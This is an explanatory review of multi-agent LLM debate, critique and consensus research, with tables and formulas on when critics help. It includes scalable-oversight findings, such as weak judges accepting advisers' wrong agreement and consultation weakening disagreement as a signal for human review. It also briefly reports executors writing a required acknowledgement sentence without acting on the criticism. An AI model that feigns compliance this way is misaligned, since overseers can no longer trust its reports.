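Chen and colleagues also applied ColMAD to mathematical reasoning and safety, using tests from *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025). The math problems came from GSM8K, an easy set of grade-school word problems, and AIME, a hard competition. For safety, they measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a response GPT-4o-mini judges to be harmful.

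Small differences in AIME scores mean very little. With 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about nine points. A protocol that solves one or two more problems than another may have done so by chance.

Yang, Yi and colleagues' results set the baseline for any hybrid on these tasks. They compared pure collaboration with self-consistency, allowing each method 16 generated answers per problem. With Qwen2.5-7B, self-consistency solved 81.3% of MATH500, a set of competition problems of mixed difficulty, and eight agents working over two rounds solved 80.2%. On AIME the order reversed, with 15.6% for self-consistency and 16.7% for the agents, though that gap is too small to mean much. Agents that read one another's work may do relatively better on very hard problems, because the correct answer is too rare to win a majority vote but another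 agent may still recognise it.

When copies of one model discussed harmful requests, the attack success rate was higher than for a single response. The agents tended to adopt helpful but unsafe responses. In mixed-model groups, the agents adopted safe responses from one another instead, and the rate gradually fell. ColMAD requires agents to accept the other side's good points. This helps if one agent refuses for a good reason, but it could do harm if the agent that complied makes a persuasive case for being helpful.

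### When agents can concede the whole answer

Another protocol with a shared goal shows why disagreement needs protection. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two AI advisers start with different answers and look for the crux, the disputed premise or step that would settle their disagreement. Each then states its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After they agree or reach five turns, a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, gives the final answer.

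The test used 620 hard questions on which exactly one adviser was right at the start. The judges chose correctly 62.1% of the time after the cooperative procedure and 49.2% after pure debate, which is no better than choosing between the two advisers at random. The cooperative procedure did better in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and test.

Simpler methods came close. Judges who read both advisers' independent arguments, with no discussion, were right 57.0% of the time. Always trusting the better adviser of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, though a user might not know in advance which adviser is better. The pair of GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking was more accurate than its better member (67.6% vs. 64.9%), but the pair of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 was much less accurate than Claude alone (56.5% vs. 64.4%).

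The judges contributed almost nothing, because the advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions and the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. A weak judge therefore benefits when the advisers agree on the right answer but has no protection when they agree on a wrong one, a problem the paper calls an agreement trap.

That happened often on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, the judges were right about 38% of the time after the cooperative procedure and about 57% after reading independent arguments. The more likely explanation is that the advisers had already agreed on the wrong answer, since the judges nearly always accepted the agreed answer. The paper instead suggests that long exchanges overloaded the judges.

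The advisers' answer changes support this. The table is calculated from the paper's counts of how often each model kept or switched its answer at each turn.

| Adviser | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o almost always switched, whether or not it had been right, so the judge could infer nothing about the truth from its concessions. Kimi gave up wrong answers much more readily than correct ones, and only its pair gained from cooperating. Asking agents to seek the truth together works only if they can tell a good argument from a bad one. When they can't, a judge who still sees both cases and is capable enough to use them has some chance of noticing the mistake.

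## Do critique-then-consensus pipelines act on the critique?

Critique-then-consensus pipelines often don't act on the critique. In the largest controlled test, a pipeline with a dedicated reviewer didn't change its answer after about two thirds of the reviewer's correct criticisms. An open discussion in which all the agents had to approve an answer nearly always changed its answer in response to correct criticism, and it solved more problems. With a weaker model in the same roles, the discussion still acted on most criticism but solved fewer problems than the pipeline, so acting on more criticism doesn't guarantee better answers.

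### The stages and how they fail

In a critique-then-consensus pipeline, agents criticize and revise a draft, which then goes to a reviewer, a vote or the whole group for approval. The critic may miss an error, the reviser may ignore a correct criticism or replace one wrong answer with another, and the last stage may approve the wrong version. Final accuracy combines all these failures. Critique uptake, the share of correct criticisms after which the answer changes, isolates the reviser's failure to act on correct criticism.

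*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* suggests that failed correction is common. It labelled the errors in 3,211 discussions that ended with a wrong answer and 500 that ended with a right one, using open models from Llama-3.2-3B to gpt-oss-120b. Reasoning errors were equally frequent in both groups (35%), but agents failed to correct something in 94% of the failed discussions, compared with 37% of the successful ones. Some of this difference is inevitable, because a discussion that ends with a right answer must have corrected any serious mistake.

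Comparisons between systems that differed in only one feature are more informative. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on the failure rate. Roles, hierarchy, team size and the choice of model also didn't significantly change how often agents ignored corrections, so calling an agent a reviewer evidently doesn't make the others act on its reviews. Access to a search tool reduced failures far more, from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require facts from several documents.

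### A reviewer or a round of approval

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues tracked criticism through each stage of a planner–executor–reviewer pipeline. They used 4,181 competition problems, many at olympiad level, with gpt-oss-120b in every role. The pipeline allows two rounds of review before it returns an answer. The executor, which writes the answer, receives the criticism as advice in a separate part of its prompt.

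In the open discussion, three peers state their confidence before each turn, and the harness picks one to speak. The peers discuss for four rounds, then hold up to two rounds of approval. Each peer can approve the current answer, reject it or propose a correction, and a correction can replace the answer immediately. No answer is released until all three approve.

An automatic checker with access to the correct answer then accepts or rejects the submission. The pipeline, the discussion and a lone agent could each submit up to three times, with a hint after a rejection.

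| Protocol | Solved in the end | Solved on first submission | Tokens per problem | Checker calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 | 1.00 |
| Lone agent with retries | 78.8% | 57.4% | 48,123 | 1.69 |
| Pipeline | 85.2% | 72.8% | 400,351 | 2.19 |
| Discussion | 89.2% | 78.6% | 616,499 | 1.35 |

Most users have no checker that knows the answer, so the first submission is a better guide to the results they would get. On first submissions, the discussion scored 21 points higher than the single agent. But the discussion also used nearly 13 times as many tokens, so the table can't show how much of the lead comes from the roles.

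The gains depended heavily on difficulty. The problems fall into ten difficulty tiers, based mostly on ratings by people who solve competition problems. The next table shows the share solved in the end and omits tiers 3 and 10, which have only 20 and 15 problems.

| Tier | Problems | Lone agent with retries | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 517 | 93% | 95% | 95% |
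| 4 | 1,106 | 86% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 1,078 | 78% | 83% | 89% |
| 6 | 497 | 69% | 79% | 83% |
| 7 | 358 | 61% | 77% | 81% |
| 8 | 328 | 69% | 84% | 87% |
| 9 | 146 | 66% | 82% | 84% |

On easy problems, a single agent did so well that collaboration could add almost nothing. On tiers 6 to 9, the pipeline scored 10 to 16 points higher than the single agent, and the discussion scored 14 to 20 points higher. The gap between the pipeline and the discussion was widest on tiers 4 and 5, and by tier 9 the pipeline's gain was most of the discussion's.

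Which protocol is worth its price depends on what a check costs. Let $T$ be the tokens per problem, $V$ the number of checker calls, $A$ the share of problems solved, and $\lambda$ the price of one check in tokens. The cost per solved problem is

$$K(\lambda) = \frac{T + \lambda V}{A}.$$

If checks are free, the lone agent uses about 61,000 tokens, the pipeline 470,000 and the discussion 691,000. The discussion needs the fewest checks, so it becomes cheaper than the pipeline once a check costs as much as about 210,000 tokens, and cheaper than the lone agent at about 990,000. A laboratory experiment could easily cost that much. The pipeline is never the cheapest of the three, whatever a check costs.

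### What happens to 1,000 useful criticisms

The pipeline's reviewer seemed to be the better critic. When it asked for a revision, the answer was wrong 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the peers in the discussion. The peers caught more of the wrong answers (87.2% against 75.4%) but raised many more false alarms.

Yang and colleagues count a criticism as useful if the answer it criticises is wrong, even if the stated reason is wrong too. Their rates imply the following outcomes for 1,000 useful criticisms under each protocol.

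| Outcome | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays the same | 664 | 65 |
| Answer changes but is still wrong | 285 | 649 |
| Answer changes and is now right | 51 | 286 |

So the more precise reviewer led to fewer than a fifth as many repairs. Uptake explains only part of this. The repair rate is the uptake multiplied by the share of changes that succeed:

$$0.336 \times 0.151 \approx 0.051, \qquad 0.935 \times 0.306 \approx 0.286.$$

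If the pipeline had changed its answer as often as the discussion did, and its success rate per change had stayed the same, it would have made about 141 repairs. That is nearly three times as many as it actually made, but only half of the discussion's total. The rest of the gap comes from the discussion's higher success rate per change.

One reason may be that a peer who objects can supply the new answer. In a transcript from Yang and colleagues, the group was about to approve a list of even numbers that ended at 1024. One peer proposed ending it at 1022, the harness replaced the old list with the new one, and the others approved the correct version. The discussion's 93.5% uptake therefore partly reflects a rule for replacing answers, and is a weaker measure of how persuasive the criticism was.

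Their example from the pipeline is less clear-cut than it looks. The problem asked for the largest starting value that keeps a certain sequence bounded. The executor answered 1, and the reviewer objected twice, the second time proposing $\sqrt{1+2^{-2019}}$. The pipeline still submitted 1, but the reviewer's answer was also wrong. The correct answer was $1+2^{-2020}$, which is very slightly larger. The second objection also seems to have come at the end of the last permitted round, so no agent could act on it. If the count includes many cases like this, the limit on rounds explains some of the low uptake.

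The discussion also acts more readily on criticism that is wrong. When the critic wrongly objected to a correct answer, the answer remained correct in 92.1% of cases in the pipeline and 70.8% in the discussion. Out of 1,000 requests for revision, justified or not, the pipeline would repair about 44 answers and spoil 11, while the discussion would repair about 184 and spoil 104. The discussion still has the larger net gain, about 80 answers compared with 33, but its advantage is much smaller than the repairs alone suggest.

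Review may not be the main source of the discussion's lead. Between the first and last candidates in each attempt, the share of correct answers rose by 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the discussion. That 0.9-point difference is small next to the discussion's 5.8-point lead on first submissions, although the comparison is only suggestive because the averages mix first attempts with retries. The discussion's first candidates were probably better because the harness selects among three agents' proposals partly by their confidence, which resembles sampling several answers and keeping a good one.

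### Attempts to raise uptake

Yang and colleagues tried two changes to make the pipeline use criticism more. In the first, the executor had to begin its reply with a sentence such as "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted ...". In the second, the harness put the criticism into the executor's main working context, next to the current answer. They ran both on all 4,181 problems.

| Version | Solved in the end | Uptake |
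|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 85.2% | 33.6% |
| Required acknowledgement | 82.5% | 17.5% or 20.0% |
| Criticism in the main context | 86.3% | 22.7% or 24.7% |
| Discussion | 89.2% | 93.5% |

(The paper gives two slightly different uptake figures for each new version.)

The acknowledgement instruction backfired. An executor can satisfy it by writing the sentence without changing its answer, and apparently often did. Yang and colleagues see the second change as a partial success because it did better than the acknowledgement on both measures. But it also solved more problems than the original pipeline despite lower uptake, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that uptake drives accuracy. They suggest that some problems were now solved before they needed a useful criticism.

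With more rounds of review, the pipeline solved 86.3% of the problems, using 557,000 tokens per problem. But 18.3% of the correct answers that were falsely flagged as wrong became incorrect, up from 8.3%.

These experiments don't isolate the cause of the low uptake. The pipeline and the discussion differ in their prompts, what each agent can see and remember, the number of rounds, and who has to approve. They also produce different wrong answers, so their critics weren't reviewing the same material. A cleaner test would give both protocols the same wrong answers with the same criticisms attached. Even within the pipeline, the executor may have failed to take in the advice or given more weight to its own reasoning.

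A smaller run on 835 of the problems, with Gemma 3 27B in the acting roles, shows why uptake shouldn't be the only target. The discussion changed its answer after 74.2% of useful criticisms and the pipeline after 9.2%, but the pipeline solved more problems (65.6%) than the lone agent (60.5%) or the discussion (58.7%). On first submissions, the pipeline solved 43.4%, a single try 42.6% and the discussion 38.3%. A weaker model may respond to criticism by replacing one error with another.

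The required content of a criticism may also matter. In *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that scores school essays from 1 to 6, using Qwen 2.5 72B for all five roles. One agent proposes a score, a second gives evidence from the essay, and a third explains why the evidence supports the score. A fourth can agree or argue for a higher or lower score, and a judge decides. In the discussions that ended with the wrong score, agents traded proposals and challenges without consistently referring to the marking criteria.

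Khatri and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that agents had to connect evidence to a named criterion, and barred two of the agents from proposing new scores. The final score then matched the human score exactly on 29 of the 72 essays, up from 20. They found the problem and tested the fix on the same essays, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. Still, the new prompts specify what counts as a useful contribution, which the acknowledgement sentence did not.

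### Voting or consensus at the last stage

After criticism and revision, the agents still have to settle on an answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways to do this, using three agents with different expert personas. Under the three consensus rules, the discussion ended when more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents agreed. Under the four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then each cast a single vote, ranked the answers, divided points among them, or approved as many as they liked.

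With Llama 3 8B, consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on three knowledge tests, while voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on three reasoning tests. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. This advice looks much less reliable given the results on individual tests and with the larger model. The table leaves out approval voting, which often failed to produce a decision. The single agent in the table reasoned step by step.

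| Test | 8B: one agent | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: one agent | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reasoning) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
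| MuSR (reasoning) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Almost all of voting's lead over consensus on reasoning comes from two tests. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, voting led by 26 points with the 8B model, which failed to follow the prompt when it worked alone or by consensus. The 70B model followed the prompt, and the lead disappeared. On SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the given text, the lead remained. Voting did better on questions the text answered, while consensus was better at recognising those it didn't.

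With the 70B model, the average advantages shrank to 4.4 points for voting on reasoning and 0.7 for consensus on knowledge. A single agent beat both methods on four of the six tests. Groups took an average of 3.4 rounds to decide by vote and 1.4 by consensus, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the decision rule from that of discussion length.

Other tests by Kaesberg and colleagues bear more directly on criticism. Asking agents to respond critically brought no reliable gain on StrategyQA. Making each agent draft its own answer before reading the others' added 3.3 points, and limiting later exchanges to the agents' solutions from the previous round added 7.4. Kaesberg and colleagues also let agents challenge the group's final answer. Agents objected to 75% of planted wrong answers. On StrategyQA, however, they challenged the group's real answers much less often when they could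 read the discussion behind them. The challenges that changed an answer brought no overall improvement. A designer who wants an independent final check might therefore hide the discussion from the agent doing the checking.

Approval voting failed because agents tended to approve everything. On MMLU, 59% of these discussions reached the five-round limit, mostly after repeated ties.

### When agreement stops being a warning

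A system that answers medical questions should also flag the answers a doctor needs to check. Disagreement among agents is an obvious signal. In November 2026, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues tested whether it is still a useful signal after the agents consult each other (*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*).

Their protocol simplifies MedAgents, one of the systems in which Wang and colleagues found silent agreement. Three agents with different specialties separately analyse a question and state an answer. A coordinator summarises their analyses in a short report. Each agent reads the report and votes again, and a final call chooses the answer. The protocol tests the consensus stage without an assigned critic. The table shows results on 1,272 questions from US medical licensing exams, before and after the agents read the report.

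| Model | Unanimous votes | Accuracy when unanimous | Agreement as an error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.2% → 96.8% | 89.9% → 84.5% | 69.2 → 54.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.3% → 96.1% | 94.0% → 92.0% | 67.8 → 57.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8% → 83.7% | 79.9% → 70.9% | 66.9 → 57.2 |

The last column is a measure called AUROC. Pick one question the system got right and one it got wrong, and let $g$ be the share of agents that voted for the most popular answer. Then

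$$\text{AUROC} = 100 \times \left[ P(g_{\text{right}} > g_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(g_{\text{right}} = g_{\text{wrong}}) \right].$$

A score of 100 means that right answers always had more agreement than wrong ones, and 50 is chance. After consultation, the scores fell close to chance, with a similar drop on 2,000 Vietnamese questions.

This is because a unanimous final vote now covered two groups of questions with very different accuracy. When the agents had agreed from the start, the final answer was right 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. When they had started with a 2–1 split and then converged, it was right only 58% to 63% of the time.

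Convergence would have been harmless if agents with the right answer had kept it. Dissenting agents adopted the majority's answer in 59% to 72% of cases when their own answer was right, and in 63% to 78% when it was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues simulated votes in which only the wrong dissenters switched and unanimity rose by about the same amount. In that simulation, the signal stayed between 61 and 68 across both sets of questions. When right and wrong dissenters switched at the same rate, it fell to between 54 and 57, as in the real votes.

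This matters for anyone who sends doubtful answers to a person. If a system based on Qwen3-32B can refer a fifth of the licensing questions and chooses them by the votes before consultation, 10.2% of the answers it keeps are wrong. Choosing by the votes after consultation raises the error rate to 15.5%, only slightly better than the 16.7% with no referrals.

Using three different models didn't solve the problem. On the Vietnamese questions, they initially agreed less often than three copies of Qwen3-32B, and their agreement was more reliable, but consultation cut the signal from 68.1 to 57.4. Most of the new agreement came from the weakest model. Showing the agents one another's full analyses instead of the report didn't help much either.

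The simplest remedy is to record the first votes and use them to decide what a person should see. Nguyen and colleagues also found that a system could stop whenever the first three analyses agreed. This used 4.5 to 7 model calls per question instead of nine, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure. In another version, the system used five independent samples to decide whether to consult at all. This beat consulting on every question in most settings, but was clearly better than self-consistency in only one of six. The evidence comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, answering multiple-choice questions with one round of consultation, so results could differ for stronger models or real cases.

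The same caution applies to the discussion that Yang and colleagues tested. Every answer submitted after deliberation has the approval of all three peers, so approval can't help a user tell the doubtful answers from the safe ones.

### Pipelines for open-ended research

Research questions have no known answers to check against, so pipelines for scientific work rely even more on their critics. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) uses two panels of three agents. Before an experiment, an innovator proposes risky hypotheses, a pragmatist assesses their feasibility, and a contrarian looks for weaknesses. Afterwards, an optimist points out strong findings, a skeptic questions their statistical significance, and a methodologist checks whether others could reproduce them. A synthesizer combines each panel's output into one document, and so decides which objections to keep. Counting how many of the skeptic's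 valid objections reach the final assessment would measure uptake.

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, is a much larger hybrid. Its agents share a research goal set by a scientist, but their hypotheses compete. According to Google Research, the system combines simulated scientific debate, ranking tournaments and a process that improves promising ideas. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the work's publication in *Nature* in May 2026 and made the system available to individual researchers.

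The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) presents one system as a way to use adversarial exchanges inside a collaborative pipeline. A generation agent reads the literature and stages debates to produce hypotheses. A reflection agent reviews them, partly by searching the web and checking their assumptions. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs by debating which is better, and an evolution agent simplifies, combines or extends ideas. The system summarises why hypotheses tend to win or lose these debates and uses the summary as feedback for the next cycle.

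The tournament produces Elo-style ratings, like those of chess players. In the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The rating describes how often a model prefers one idea to another. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that debate scores, tournaments and reviewer agents all come down to one model grading another. An idea that appeals to the ranking model could rise even if it is false, and feedback from the tournament would then encourage more ideas like it.

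Laboratory experiments are a better test, and *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that they supported some of the co-scientist's hypotheses, which is rare for systems that generate research ideas. But these experiments evaluate the whole system, including its model, literature searches, computation and the scientists who, Nature Asia reports, remain involved. To isolate the effect of mixing roles, researchers would have to run the system without the debates or the tournament, give it the same computation, and test hypotheses from both versions without knowing which version produced them. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of that kind.

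## When does a critic repair more answers than it spoils?

A critic helps most when many of the first answers are wrong and it can check its objections against evidence. When most of the first answers are right, even a fairly accurate critic can lower the score, because it has many more right answers to challenge than wrong ones to fix.

The result also depends on how readily the answering agent accepts criticism. The pipeline Yang and colleagues tested left most correct criticism unused. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem, an agent that accepted almost everything its critic wrote.

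### One critic, two tasks

Parmar and colleagues at Meta used a generator–critic loop to clean data tables. The generator reads a table and proposes a list of faulty cells or cleaning steps. The critic, instructed to find errors, checks each proposal against the table, then accepts it, rejects it or asks for a revision, and gives its evidence. The generator then revises its list, and the loop runs for up to three rounds.

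In error detection, the models looked for typos, missing values and other faults planted in real tables. The score is F1, which weights precision and recall equally. In workflow generation, they wrote a sequence of cleaning steps, such as splitting a column of full names and standardising the dates. The score here is factual consistency, the share of steps that refer to an existing column.

| Model | Detection, alone | Detection, with critic | Workflows, alone | Workflows, with critic |
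|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 19.1 | 46.5 | 87.1 | 85.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8 | 38.8 | 79.6 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 15.0 | 22.6 | 91.2 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.5 | 21.9 | 80.0 | 64.5 |

With a critic, Claude gained 27.4 points at detecting errors, while the four models lost between 1.6 and 15.5 points at writing workflows. Extra samples don't seem to explain Claude's gain. A majority vote over five attempts scored 17.6, slightly worse than one attempt, although they used less than half as many tokens as the critic loop.

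Almost all of Gemini's 31-point gain with a critic is a formatting artefact. Working alone, it scored zero on 87 of the 100 tables because its output wasn't valid JSON, which the scoring program expected. With stricter formatting instructions, it scored 37.4 alone, 1.4 points below its score with a critic.

The losses on workflows are less certain than they look in the table. They come from 50 tasks per model (20 for Gemini), and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude's loss of 7 points on a later set of 84 tasks was significant. But in the first experiment, the critic hardly changed how clean Claude's final tables were (89.4% of cells were correct without it and 89.9% with it). The critic mostly led the generator to add steps for columns that didn't exist.

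In the transcripts, the critic raised an average of 23.5 objections per task, and Claude agreed with 95.3% of them. Only 48.1% of the steps Claude added during the exchange addressed a real problem in the data. Parmar and colleagues call this critique-induced confusion.

Whether a task involves judging or writing doesn't fully explain whether a critic helps. The critic raised Claude's F1 score from 20.6 to 46.7 when Claude had to write corrections for many faulty cells, but lowered its accuracy from 92% to 77% when it had to write a single description of a table. A critic can check a corrected cell against the rest of the table, but an overall description is harder to check.

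### The condition for a net gain

Let $g$ be the share of the generator's answers that are right, $c$ the critic's accuracy in judging them, and $f$ the chance that the generator fixes an error after the critic flags it. (The paper writes these as $p_g$, $p_c$ and $p_r$.) A share $1-g$ of the answers are wrong. The critic catches a fraction $c$ of those, and the generator fixes a fraction $f$ of what the critic catches. A share $g$ are right, and the critic wrongly objects to a fraction $1-c$ of those. If the generator always gives way, the loop brings a net gain when repairs exceed damage:

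$$(1-g)\,c\,f > g\,(1-c).$$

Solving for the critic's accuracy gives

$$c > \frac{g}{g + (1-g)f}.$$

Suppose the generator fixes 80% of the errors that the critic flags. If the generator is right 80% of the time, the critic must be right more than 83% of the time to repair more answers than it spoils. If the generator is right only 30% of the time, that threshold falls to about 35%. Out of 100 answers, a critic with 80% accuracy would repair about 13 and spoil 16 with the first generator, but repair about 45 and spoil 6 with the second.

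The chance of a successful fix, $f$, also matters. Parmar and colleagues put it near 1 for error detection, where the generator only has to withdraw a false alarm, and at about 0.2 for open-ended writing. At $f = 0.2$, a critic would need 97% accuracy to help a generator that is right 87% of the time, like Claude on workflows. The paper's simpler rule, that a critic helps if it is more accurate than the generator, holds only when every flagged error gets fixed. In the first example above, a critic with 82% accuracy would satisfy the simpler rule and still do net harm.

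The formula uses a single accuracy for two different skills, catching wrong answers and leaving right ones alone. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, avoids this by measuring outcomes directly. Let $r$ be the share of wrong answers that end up right after a revision step, and $d$ the share of right answers that end up wrong. The change in accuracy is then exactly

$$(1-g)\,r - g\,d,$$

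so the step helps only if $r/d$ is greater than $g/(1-g)$. That threshold is 3 when the first answers are 75% right and 19 when they are 95% right. At 95%, a step that spoils more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

On three sets of hard questions in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), one correction method repaired 40.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. Another repaired 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. If these rates stayed the same on easier questions, the first method would stop helping once the model got about 84% of answers right before correction, and the second at about 91%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this is a particular concern for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

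Weaker models have more to gain from criticism. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), an explicit self-criticism stage helped the smallest model most, raising Qwen2.5-1.5B from 55.6% to 58.0% on MATH500. The same arithmetic fits the results for agents told always to oppose. If such an agent objects to every answer and the generator always accepts the objection, then with $f$ at 0.8 the exchange helps only when fewer than 44% of the first answers are right.

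The rates also depend on which model advises which. Reitich gave one model another's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and asked it to solve them again. Llama 3.2 started with 83.8% right. After reading Mistral's solutions, it fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 right ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. These helpers supplied solutions instead of criticism, but here too accuracy rises only when fixes outnumber spoiled answers.

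The surest way to avoid spoiling right answers is to leave them alone, if something can identify them. Reitich reanalyses an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school maths problems. Reviewing every answer reduced the number of right answers from 191 to 183, while using the answer key to revise only the wrong ones raised it to 195. Without an answer key, programmers can still run tests and keep any version that passes.

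### Does the critic's tone matter?

Parmar and colleagues wrote six sets of instructions for the critic. The adversarial critic had to challenge every claim, and the second had the same instructions without the hostile language. The third only verified facts, the fourth acted as a constructive collaborator, the fifth worked through a checklist, and the sixth had minimal instructions. The table shows the change in points compared with Claude working alone. Results marked with an asterisk come from only 20 tasks, and the rest from 100 or 200.

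| Critic | Workflows | Filling in missing values | Detection, planted errors | Detection, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | −6.7 | −2.0 | +18.5 | −2.0 |
| Hostile language removed | −7.4 | −3.0 | +21.9* | +1.0 |
| Verification | −2.9* | −1.5 | +12.3 | +1.0 |
| Constructive | −2.8* | −1.5 | +27.2* | +4.0 |
| Checklist | +1.2 | −10.5 | +12.6 | 0.0 |
| Minimal | +1.1* | −6.5 | +22.6* | −16.0 |

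Politeness made little difference on the 100 workflow tasks, where the first two versions both did badly. Among the three critics tested on 100 tables, the adversarial one was best at detecting planted errors. The constructive critic looks better still, but three of the four highest scores in that column come from only 20 tables each.

The number of objections may matter more than their tone. The adversarial critic raised about eight times as many objections as the checklist critic, which raised three per task and did no harm on workflows. The checklist critic failed at filling in missing values for a different reason. One of its checks was whether a proposed value already appeared in the table, which is a poor test for a missing value. It wrongly rejected 66.3% of valid answers.

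Better instructions can probably avoid most of the harm on workflows, but without bringing a clear gain. Parmar and colleagues conclude instead that the harm on generative tasks is structural and that no wording removes it. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because a loss of 1.5 points on 200 questions is only three questions, and two of the six critics slightly improved workflows.

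*Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori et al., 2026) isolated the effect of detail in criticism. Seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters translated sentences from the British and German parliaments, and a model criticized each translation. A separate model then rewrote each criticism in a short and a long version. Both versions kept the same score, main problem and recommendation, but the short one left out most of the supporting detail. Each translator revised its work after reading one of the two versions.

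Short criticism led to better translations than long criticism for every translator in every language direction, 42 combinations in all. On an automatic quality scale from 0 to 100, translations averaged 83.3 after short criticism and 80.7 after long criticism. The original translations had averaged 83.5, so short criticism mainly did less damage. In a smaller test, a second attempt with no criticism improved the translations by 0.4 points.

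The weakest translator, Mistral-7B, gained 1.3 points when Liu and colleagues chose its best critic after seeing the results. Four stronger translators scored lower after revision than before, even with their best critics, which is consistent with the repair-and-damage condition. Liu and colleagues also varied the tone of the criticism, but the model that rewrote it often changed its severity too, so the results are hard to interpret. Only seven of the 12 negative rewrites checked fully preserved the original judgement.

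A better critique also doesn't guarantee a better revision. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), larger models wrote critiques that a judge model rated more highly, but the same writer's revisions didn't reliably improve. *Seq@K* (2026) describes one way this can happen, where a revision addresses all the feedback but breaks a requirement that the earlier version met.

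### A critic that can run code

Since the workflow critic often objected to problems that didn't exist, Parmar and colleagues let it write and run short Python programs on the data table. They then also told the generator to accept only objections that cited specific evidence in the data. As a control, they had a single agent check its own workflow with the same ability to run code. The results table shows Claude's factual consistency on 84 tasks, or 78 for the self-check.

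| Set-up | Factual consistency |
|---|---|
| One agent | 81.4% |
| One agent, checking itself with code | 80.1% |
| Critic without code | 74.3% |
| Critic with code | 81.7% |
| Critic with code, generator requires evidence | 86.7% |

Letting the critic run code removed the harm it did, and adding the evidence rule then produced a statistically significant gain of 5.3 points over the single agent. Qwen3 recovered similarly, scoring 90.7% alone, 79.3% with an ordinary critic, and 93.0% with a critic that could run code. Parmar and colleagues didn't report the evidence rule for Qwen3, which was already more selective and accepted only about 60% of its critic's objections.

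The formula assumes that the generator is equally willing to accept good and bad objections, and the evidence rule works by changing that. In an earlier test without code, the rule cut Claude's agreement with its critic from 95.3% to 60.3%, and Claude mostly rejected objections that had no evidence behind them. This reduces damage without losing as many repairs.

Parmar and colleagues' experiment doesn't prove their claim that a separate adversarial critic is essential, because the single agent had the code but not the evidence rule. In the fair comparison, the self-checking agent and the critic with code but no evidence rule differ by only 1.6 points. Most of the gain appeared when the generator became more selective, and a single agent might benefit from the same rule.

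The experiment also measured success narrowly, by factual consistency, which means only that a step refers to a real column. A few lines of ordinary code could check that without a critic. The experiment would be more convincing if the final tables had also become more accurate.

### How well does the condition predict?

According to the paper's abstract, the condition correctly predicts all nine of the study's task types and has "zero false positives" across 19 published comparisons. Neither result is a strong test of the condition. For the paper's own tasks, Parmar and colleagues mostly labelled the critic's accuracy "high" or "low" instead of measuring it. In one task, the generator was already right 98% of the time, so the critic would have needed more than 98% accuracy to help, and the label "high" doesn't show whether it had that. Four of the ten effects in the table of predictions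 (the text counts nine) are also within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, so their signs mean little.

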